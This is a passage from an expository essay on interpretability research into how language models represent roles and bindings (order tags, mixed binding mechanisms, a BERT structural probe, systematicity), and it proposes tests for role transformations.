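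Later work suggests the tags are more orderly than this. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) studied stories in which two characters each change the state of an object. They found that the model marks characters, objects and states by their order of mention, and uses these marks to retrieve what a character believes. A dictionary of features could in principle contain an entry for "mentioned first".

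Language models sometimes need more than order to record what goes with what. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger examined nine language models on ten tasks with lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie". When the list was short, the models could answer "Who loves pie?" from the position of the fact in the list. In longer lists, position became unreliable for facts in the middle, and the models also relied on the word "pie" and on a direct pointer to "Ann". A description that combined all three mechanisms agreed with the models' predictions 95 per cent of the time. These tasks are simple, but they show that one model can bind the same pair of words in several ways.

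Some relations are not in any single word's vector. In BERT, an earlier language model, researchers found a table of weights M for which

|Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ|² ≈ the number of grammatical links between words i and j

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the activation vectors of the two words. A dictionary that describes one word at a time cannot list this relation, because it appears only when we compare two words. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between words.

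### Adding roles to the dictionary

None of this refutes the claim that features are directions, since "John as lover" is a direction in a tensor product, and so is a tag. A sufficiently large dictionary could list them all, but it would have the fault that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in role features. "John as lover" and "John as loved" would be unrelated entries, with no explanation of why a model that has one also has the other. The dictionary would also list the tag "first" beside "Ann" and beside "pie" without the rule that items with matching tags belong together.

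Researchers who want to know what a model represents about relations therefore need a theory of roles as well as a dictionary of directions. Active features for "deceives", "the user" and "the company" do not show who is deceiving whom, which matters if researchers hope to rule out dangerous behaviour. The dictionary alone is enough if they only want to know whether a text mentions deception.

Such a theory would also shorten the dictionary. If a model can place 1,000 people in any of 50 roles, a plain dictionary needs 50,000 entries. A dictionary with roles needs only 1,000 entries for people and 50 rules, each of which turns a person's direction into the direction for that person in a particular role.

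Researchers don't yet know whether real models have such rules, but they can test for them. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for one linear transformation that pairs up many apparently redundant features. A stricter test would fit the transformation on some people and use it to predict the "loved" direction for others. If adding the predicted direction made the model behave as though someone loved that person, the model would have a role that applies to new fillers, which is what systematicity requires. If the predictions failed for most people, and no other general mechanism such as tags served the same purpose, the model would have learned its combinations one at a time.
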